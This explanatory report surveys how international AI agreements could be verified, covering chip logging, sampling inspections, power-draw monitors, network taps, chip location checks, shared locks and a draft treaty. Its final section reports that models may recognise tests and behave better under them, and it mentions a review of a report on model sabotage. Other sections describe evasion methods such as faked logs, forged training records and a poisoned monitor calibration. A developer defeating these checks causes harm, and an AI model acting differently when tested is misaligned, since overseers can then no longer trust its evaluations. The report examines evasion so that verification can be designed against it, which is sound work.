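AI development shares features with both the easy and the hard cases. A large data centre, like a battleship, takes time to build and is hard to hide. The work inside is less visible and has many civilian uses, and the same building may hold trade secrets and military projects. The INF sensor suggests a way to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy, by designing chip checks that establish one agreed fact and reveal little else.

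### Applying the record to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess countries' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She considered how difficult each would be technically, whether it needed international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. Three examples show how the ratings work:

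- **A public database of open sources** scored high. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reports by developers** scored in the middle. Companies already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, and could add summaries of their computing use or details of outside audits.
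- **A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre** scored low, because it needs an international body with the power to demand one.

These ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, but a tool that needs no cooperation from the people it watches may also reveal little about them. The hardware inventory is the least feasible of the three but probably the most useful for an agreement between rivals, because it would give inspectors something to check. Krawec's stronger recommendation is to compare open sources, declarations and inspections with one another. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq relied too heavily on what Iraq declared.

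*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Two-party treaties almost always had the parties inspect each other, while nearly half of the mechanisms in larger treaties used institutional inspectors. These inspectors also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties did. The paper therefore proposes a new international inspectorate for AI, which would continuously monitor signs such as electricity use and chip exports and send people to investigate anomalies.

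Their most original idea is that an unexplained anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The idea responds to the fact that countries have not used challenge inspections. They argue that countries do not request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector. That can only be part of the explanation, since nobody has requested one against a country without a protector either. Automatic triggers would also address several of the other likely reasons. No accuser would have to reveal its sources or risk embarrassment, and an inspection would seem less hostile if innocent countries regularly had them.

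The difficulty is deciding how sensitive to make the trigger for an inspection. If an agreement covered 500 data centres and each had a 2% chance a year of an innocent anomaly, inspectors would make about ten unnecessary visits a year, and each might expose secrets. A less sensitive trigger would reduce the visits but make cheating easier. A country can still refuse to admit inspectors, as Russia did in 2022. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose study came out of a two-day research event, leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

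AI inspectors would probably be hard to recruit, because international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures for chemical weapons last decades, but those for AI might need constant revision because its abilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### How countries leave

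Finke's survey compares the withdrawal clauses of several of these treaties. Many let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the country itself judges whether they have. Notice periods vary widely.

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
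| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that one more day was enough |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without using the withdrawal clause, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

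Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which falls within this range. He would pair it with a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He would include no right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

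A notice period gives the other members time to respond only if the departing country has not already started building. A country that had secretly finished its data centre could give the required four months' notice and begin training the day after it expired, while its rivals were still building theirs.

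## Checking declared chips and training runs

New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but an inspector would learn very little from counting AI models, because a trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy or delete in minutes. Most proposals for checking AI agreements therefore focus on compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and on the specialised chips that provide it.

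### Why inspectors would start with chips

Developers train leading models on thousands of these chips at once, for weeks or months. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that governments can control chips more easily than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects.

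Very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor every new AI chip from the factory onwards.

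But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. A company can use the same hardware to train a medical model or one that breaks into computer networks, and only the code and data will differ. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to find out which training runs a set of chips had carried out, and later designs have built on it.

### Shavit's scheme, step by step

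Shavit assumes that the developer might cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply. The rule could limit the total computation in a training run, ban certain kinds of training data, or forbid models that score above a threshold on agreed tests.

**The chips keep a log.** A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many. At random moments, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip and copy its share of the weights to the developer's own storage. The firmware would also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the copied weights, and store it in a log on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint alone. If the timing were predictable, the developer could load harmless weights just before each log entry.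 In Shavit's example, each chip makes an entry about once every ten days.

**The developer keeps a training record.** It contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the whole model saved during training. For every fingerprint of model weights that inspectors find on a chip, the developer must provide the record of a training run that would have produced those weights.

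**Inspectors would re-run parts of the training**, because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. They would pick two neighbouring saved copies of the model, train the earlier one on the recorded data and check whether the result is close to the later one. They can't expect an exact match, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic make repeated runs drift apart. If the record is genuine, inspectors can use it to calculate how much computation the run used and check what data went into it.

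**Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips.** They could visit the data centre, or the developer could send the selected chips to a neutral site after removing any sensitive storage. The inspectors would compare each chip's serial number with their list, read its fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

**Governments would track chips from the factory.** An international directory would record who owns each chip. If chips disappeared between the factory and a data centre, the last holder would be responsible. Without this step, a developer could secretly buy extra chips and use them to train a forbidden model.

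The training record contains the developer's most valuable secrets, so Shavit would not let inspectors read it. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the record, then later load the real data and weights into a small computing cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. Programs there would confirm that the data and weights matched the hashes, re-run the chosen segments, check the results against the rules and report whether the developer had passed.

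### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and used 300 of them, or 3%, for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines one chip at random has a 97% chance of missing the run. The chance of missing it falls with each further check, so the probability of catching at least one of the guilty chips is:

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Here *f* is the fraction of chips that took part and *n* is the number of random checks. If *f* is 3%, 100 checks give about a 95% chance of catching the developer. If *f* is 0.1%, 100 checks give less than a 10% chance, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95%. In general, a 95% chance requires *n* to be roughly 3/*f*.

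The total number of chips isn't in the formula, but it matters when the size of the forbidden run is fixed, because the same run uses a smaller fraction of a larger stock. Shavit's example is a projected run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which would occupy around 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, 60 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run. If inspectors had to search among ten million chips around the world, they would need about 6,000 checks a year for the same chance.

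His own formula also allows for the chance that a chip used in a violation logged nothing. This adjustment makes little difference, because a chip that logs an entry every ten days on average has about a 95% chance of logging something in a month. Using fewer chips for longer doesn't help the developer much either, since inspectors then have more opportunities to examine each one.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million fairly powerful chips. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, or four or five every working day, that would take 232 people, compared with the 280 nuclear inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed, other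 things being equal, but the inspectorate would still be modest by international standards. A larger forbidden run would require fewer inspectors, because more chips would hold evidence of it.

Chips missing from the directory have no chance of being in the sample, so these calculations do not cover a hidden data centre.

### When the logs are false

The sampling formula assumes that every chip used in a forbidden run holds either accurate evidence of the run or visible signs of tampering. Suppose 3% of the chips were used in such a run, but the developer faked the logs on nine out of ten of them without leaving a trace. Only 0.3% of all the chips would then hold evidence of the run, and 100 checks would have about a 26% chance of finding one. If the developer could fake all the logs this way, no number of checks would reveal the run.

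Shavit accepts that a government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its electronic protections. He relies on most such attacks leaving physical damage that an inspector could see. This argument is reasonable when a company tampers with chips it has bought. It is much weaker if the chipmaker helps its own government by building firmware with a secret way to switch off the logs, because that requires no physical damage. Chinese inspectors would worry about this with Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors with Huawei's.

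Developers could also forge the training record. Researchers have already forged records that passed an earlier version of the re-running test, which was designed to settle who owned a model. The problem Shavit addresses is harder, because a cheating developer knows the genuine record and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the original training.

Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. A cheat would then have to prepare a false record without knowing which weights the chips would log. But in some forms of reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. Shavit left a provably secure version of the test as an open problem.

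Some later work makes re-running easier. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied how to reproduce the quirks of AI chips' arithmetic, so that an auditor could repeat a calculation on an ordinary processor. The more exactly auditors can repeat a calculation, the harder it is to pass off a false result as hardware noise.

The firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until somebody solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer had agreed to have monitored.

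### Three later designs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organised the problem around three goals that governments might have.

- **Locating AI chips.** Inspectors could count them and install cameras, or the chips could report their own positions.
- **Showing that known chips are not training a very large model.** Inspectors could add up what the chips did, re-run samples of the work or restrict the connections between chips.
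- **Showing that test results are authentic.** A government needs to know that the model it tested is the one the developer actually uses. A secure area inside the chip could run only code that both sides had approved and confirm that the weights were the same.

The last goal is closest to what Amodei asked the Security Council for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Each could in principle detect violations on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

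| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Log what the chip does | Governments may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use and compare it with the declared work | The methods for analysing the readings are unfinished |
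| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Staff may be loyal, or few may know |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Gather evidence without cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several imperfect layers of verification can work well together. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But some of the layers are less independent than others. A government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can probably also make them lie in interviews.

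The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposes putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and sending the sensitive analysis to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. That second site would do the same job as Shavit's trusted cluster.

### How ready are they?

Scher and Thiergart are the most hopeful about verifying an agreement that is needed soon. They say most of the mechanisms they describe require years of further research, but they think inspectors with enough access could make up for much of the missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but that a determined government could probably get around the technical layers of verification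 until researchers make substantial progress.

These estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what governments will allow. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement. Harack and colleagues assume the rules might have to cover secret military and intelligence work, and that developers can split training among many small data centres. An inspector who can stand beside the machines and question the staff needs much less technology than one who must stay outside.

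The Oxford report's caution seems justified for military sites, since even the United States backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the INF talks. Scher and Thiergart's view is more plausible for commercial data centres, because their owners already let in auditors and customers' engineers.

How much inspectors must see also depends on the rule. To enforce a limit on computation, they need to confirm one number. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a stricter treaty under which developers would also submit their training methods and data for review, to check for forbidden improvements. Developers guard those details closely, and a rival's inspectors could learn from the review how to build a better model.

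### Measuring power

A chip's power draw varies with the work it does. During training, the chip repeatedly updates the model's weights, and these updates produce a recognisable pattern in the current. An inspector can measure this pattern with a sensor on the power cable, without seeing the model or the data, or trusting the chip's software.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested the idea on one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training. For three of them, the software caught at least 99% of the disguised training, even when the type of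 disguise was new to it.

The remaining disguise mixed permitted work with a light form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. It lowered the detection rate to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looked for individual weight updates raised the rate to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips' own software instead of an external sensor. This method was 98% accurate across nine types of chip but only 43% accurate against a similar disguise. An operator can also falsify software readings, so the external sensor is better for checks between rivals.

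In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson recorded the permitted work and programmed a monitor to raise an alarm about anything else, instead of teaching it what training looks like. He made 23.4 hours of recordings on a single H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

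This is a very good result, but it depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson showed how to corrupt one. He added 18 samples of training, 90 seconds in total, to the 340 five-second samples of permitted work used to set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It also raised fewer false alarms and still detected undisguised training more than 99% of the time, so an inspector who tested it with ordinary training would have thought it was working.

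Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip was doing during the recording, which requires some access to the operator's code. Kimpson also used a tiny model and did not test the monitor against an operator who studied it and then adjusted the disguise. The experiments are encouraging evidence about one chip, but leading developers train on thousands of chips together, and much less is known about a whole data centre.

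Power readings can also support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm declared jobs that used 6.8 million, only 400,000 remain, and the centre could not have completed a forbidden run that needs three million. The most obvious way for a developer to cheat is to claim that an ordinary job took longer than it did and use the extra chip-hours for the forbidden run. To catch this, inspectors must know how efficiently each job should have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

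### Watching and limiting the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre with the outside world. The device would hash everything that passed through and send the inspector only the hashes. The inspector could later choose some at random and ask the developer to produce the original data inside a secure facility, where programs would check that it matched the declared work. The arithmetic is the same as for chips. If the developer had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

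The design is meant for a developer and an inspector who don't trust each other. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, so the developer can see exactly what the inspector receives and confirm that no secrets are leaking. The device also evens out message timing and replaces certain technical fields with random numbers that both sides help generate, because the developer could otherwise hide information in the timing or the fields.

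The device has a practical advantage over mechanisms inside the chip because neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of detecting sabotaged chips gives enough assurance against the most capable attackers. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but so far it exists only as a design. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, but it would not stop the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk, and the device would reveal little if the developer used the forbidden model inside the building.

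Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction on the network, which would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. A chatbot's answers are short texts, which can pass through a slow connection. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data. Updates for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. Sending them once over a connection of ten megabytes a second would take more than two days, and training can require many thousands of exchanges.

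Inspectors could enforce such a limit by checking the cables and continuing to monitor them, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think it would require only minor changes to existing technology. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works now might be too high in a few years.

### Security inside and beside the chip

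Some of the hardware that Shavit's scheme needs already exists. Many AI chips can reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature. Nvidia also sells chips with "confidential computing", a protected mode that can hide data from the machine's owner. Companies bought these features to protect themselves from hackers, but under an agreement between the United States and China, the chips would have to resist a well-resourced government, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could.

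*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would issue receipts showing what data the chip had processed and how, and inspectors could combine these to trace how a developer had produced a finished model. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip, and in one version it would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one form of this system in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

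The receipts could protect secrets well, because inspectors would need only the conclusions, not the data. But a developer could still leave out computation done elsewhere, for example by using an undeclared data centre to generate excellent training examples and then declaring them as ordinary data. The receipt would be accurate but would omit much of the computation used to produce the model.

Neither Washington nor Beijing would readily trust a secure processor made by the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how researchers could develop tools that both countries trust. The group includes American and Chinese authors, which is a useful start, but they conclude that the mechanisms need more testing and the involvement of public authorities.

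### Checking where chips are

Companies and governments have done more work on locating chips than on any other part of the problem, because the United States wants to stop smugglers taking advanced chips to China. The favoured method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

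The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key, because a computer at the approved address could then respond in place of a chip in another country. It is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that puts the best available accuracy at about 20 miles. That can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. The imprecision helps protect secrets, since a government may be willing to reveal which region its chips are in but not which building.

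CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends combining these signals with physical inspections of suspicious cases. It concludes that the system's cost would be significant but feasible, and that it would give investigators useful leads. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the proposed Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could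 do the tracking. In mid-November, the Senate was considering including the bill in the annual defence act.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming a chip's identity and location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement.

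The announcement is good evidence that location checks can work outside a laboratory. But 100,000 chips are only about 0.5% of the estimated 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The system also lets an American company report to the American government, so it would do little to reassure China about chips in the United States.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that governments could introduce checks on the location, users and uses of exported chips within about a year, and that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. Its timetable is shorter than the Oxford report's largely because the United States can refuse to sell chips to customers who won't accept checks. The United States doesn't have that power over a government that makes its own chips.

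### Locks that need several governments

Monitoring can reveal a forbidden training run to other governments, but a lock on the chips could prevent it. One version is an offline licence, which lets a chip do a certain amount of work before it needs a new authorisation code. Another is a kill switch that turns the chip off. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found kill switches in four and offline licences in three. Seven included on-site inspectors.

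A lock works on the same principle as the encrypted backups in California, whose contents the host could not reveal because it could not read them. If a data centre needs a code that its own government doesn't have, that government cannot start a forbidden run just by ordering it. The lock can also work while revealing very little about what the chip is doing, so it can protect commercial and military secrets better than most inspections.

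Governments would still have to agree on who can turn the chips off. Suppose five countries each hold a key. If a chip needs all five keys to run, any one country can shut down the others' data centres, including those that support hospitals and armies. If all five countries have to agree before a chip is turned off, a country accused of cheating can block the shutdown. Requiring three keys out of five avoids both problems, but any three countries can then threaten the other two.

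Baker and colleagues warn that tools of this kind could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Even so, a government would have good reason to keep its military chips outside the system. No country has adopted a shared lock for AI chips, and researchers would first have to find a way to stop a government from removing the protection from a chip in its own building, which is the same problem as with the logs.

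## Finding undeclared projects, and what counting chips misses

Inspectors can use logs, sensors and locks only on chips they know about. An undeclared facility, meaning a data centre that a state has not reported under an agreement, would have none of these measures. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991, when they accounted for all the declared fuel while a weapons programme carried on elsewhere.

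Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control. Governments then have three tasks: prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored facility, and find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

The first two tasks have crude fallbacks. Inspectors can cut the power to a data centre they don't trust, and governments can halt production at a factory they can't track. Neither fallback depends much on how many chips a violation requires. Finding hidden buildings has no such fallback, and smaller ones are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that as dangerous AI comes to need less hardware, the search for hidden chips will fail first.

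In a comparison of eight proposed agreements, two included no method of finding hidden facilities. The other six all relied partly on satellites. Most of the detail in the proposals concerned chips that inspectors had already located.

If chip tracking works, the search gets easier because no new chips could reach a hidden site. Governments would only have to find chips that already existed when the agreement began.

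### How small a data centre can satellites see?

Researchers measure AI hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal in performance to one Nvidia H100 chip. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their cooling equipment. A data centre of that size can fit in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings that small have. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, the whole data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

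The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, by Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. With so few smaller sites in the sample, the exact threshold is uncertain. Intelligence agencies may also be able to detect smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one. There were an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, too many to check that way.

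Sales records cover more of the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, without naming the owners, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But an owner's name doesn't reveal which building the chips are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15% of the total.

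These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Deliberate concealment makes detection even less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal.

### A forbidden training run in 29 days

Whether this matters depends on the rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. A cluster of 1,000 then performs:

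*1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁷ operations a second*

At that speed, 10²⁴ operations take about 29 days. A data centre a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect could therefore exceed the treaty's main limit in a month.

The other proposals that specify a limit use a higher one, either 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. The table uses the same assumptions to show how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit.

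| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a violator would need about 80,000 chips to exceed it within a year, and satellites would probably spot the site unless the violator had gone to great lengths to hide it. This is a good argument for a high limit, but it weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

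### The draft treaty's answer

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to control it. They think learning to do so could take decades. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries to enforce the halt.

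The draft would ban small data centres outside the monitoring system. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access, and if they couldn't establish what some chips were doing, those chips would have to stay off.

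Anyone could still own 16 chips without monitoring. Under the drafters' more optimistic assumptions about speed, that many chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Declared facilities could train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the American and Chinese inspectors on site both approved in writing. The upper limit is strict by today's standards, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model.

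This design has an advantage over a rule that covers only training. An inspector who finds 1,000 undeclared chips doesn't have to prove what anyone used them for, because their location is already a violation. But the inspector still has to find them. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips are easy to locate and 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

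The draft proposes ordinary police work to find the chips that counting misses. A government can question the technicians who build data centres, search distributors' sales records and require owners to report their chips. This should work against a company hiding chips from its own government, but it is much less useful when the government itself is hiding them. In that case the draft relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

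The inspection clause has a serious weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if an executive council approved each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, no single country can veto an inspection.

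A veto would raise suspicion, and the other country could still act on its own intelligence. The draft also lets members take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence, and treats pre-emptive self-defence as possibly justified. After Iraq, that should cause some unease, because a government that refused inspectors to protect military secrets could face an attack on a data centre that was breaking no rule.

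### Checking limits on research

Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same chips, so the draft treaty restricts research too. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, methods of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on chips alone would gradually lose its effect.

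*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check or support such limits. It also gives the best reason to doubt them, which is that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the sampled innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the number of chips the draft would let anyone own without monitoring, so a secret research team might not need any illegal chips.

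The team would have more trouble putting its ideas to use. Many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big clusters to find out which ones work at scale. If those clusters are monitored, inspectors can search the code for undeclared training methods. They could keep the results of the original research off most of the world's chips, even though they would miss the research itself. A government with its own hidden data centre would escape this check.

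Inspectors could also monitor the researchers whose skills are relevant to the most advanced models, who number perhaps in the tens of thousands. They could interview these researchers, track their job changes and station auditors at their companies, much as the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Rewards might encourage informants to come forward. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

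Criminal penalties would probably reduce frontier research a lot even without good detection, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. The paper's informal and speculative estimate is that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This estimate assumes that people still do the work. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project could run copies of them instead of hiring people, leaving far fewer people to interview or to report the project.

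Critics have good reason to worry about abuse. A government could use a register of scientists, monitoring software on their computers and advance review of their publications to suppress research or dissent that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Well-meaning officials could also block harmless work, because it is hard to predict where research will lead.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course threatens freedom more, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power with little public oversight. This persuades only people who already think superintelligence is likely and near. Others would be accepting definite restrictions to avoid a danger they doubt. Confidential whistleblower channels are easier to defend because they intrude little and are among the most promising ways to expose a secret project.

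### Compute measures scale, not safety

Even a perfectly enforced compute limit would be an imprecise way to control dangerous AI. It would restrict a large model that predicts how proteins fold but miss a small one that is very good at breaking into computers. The draft treaty allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that officials consider safe, which helps avoid restricting harmless large models but doesn't help catch dangerous small ones.

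Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance could suddenly make a limit that had seemed safe far too high.

A training limit also doesn't remove the models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The draft would cap further training of such models at 10²³ operations. Checking what people do with a finished model is much harder, and the drafters don't know how well inspectors could do it.

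Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. So governments that want to regulate abilities have to test finished models or rely on someone else's tests.

### Outside testing

METR has tested and reviewed several companies' models from the outside. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside their companies. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model and evidence Anthropic had not published.

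METR (2026) also reviewed the section on AI that automates research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. By May it had published a review and an updated version, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. It promised another review if the revisions materially affected its opinions.

Confidential access lets reviewers check a company's claims against evidence the public never sees. But the company has to agree to share that evidence, and reviewers may not know what else exists.

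Testing is also difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks but recognises four tests out of five and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see it misbehave in only 1% of tests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that evaluators have no reliable method for dealing with models' growing awareness of tests. The EU can require a developer to switch off its logs, but that would not stop the model from noticing a test.

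A test is therefore better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model designs a working cyberattack, the testers know that it can. A failure is less conclusive, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have held back. Tests could support a rule that developers must report dangerous abilities they find, but they cannot establish that a model has none.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

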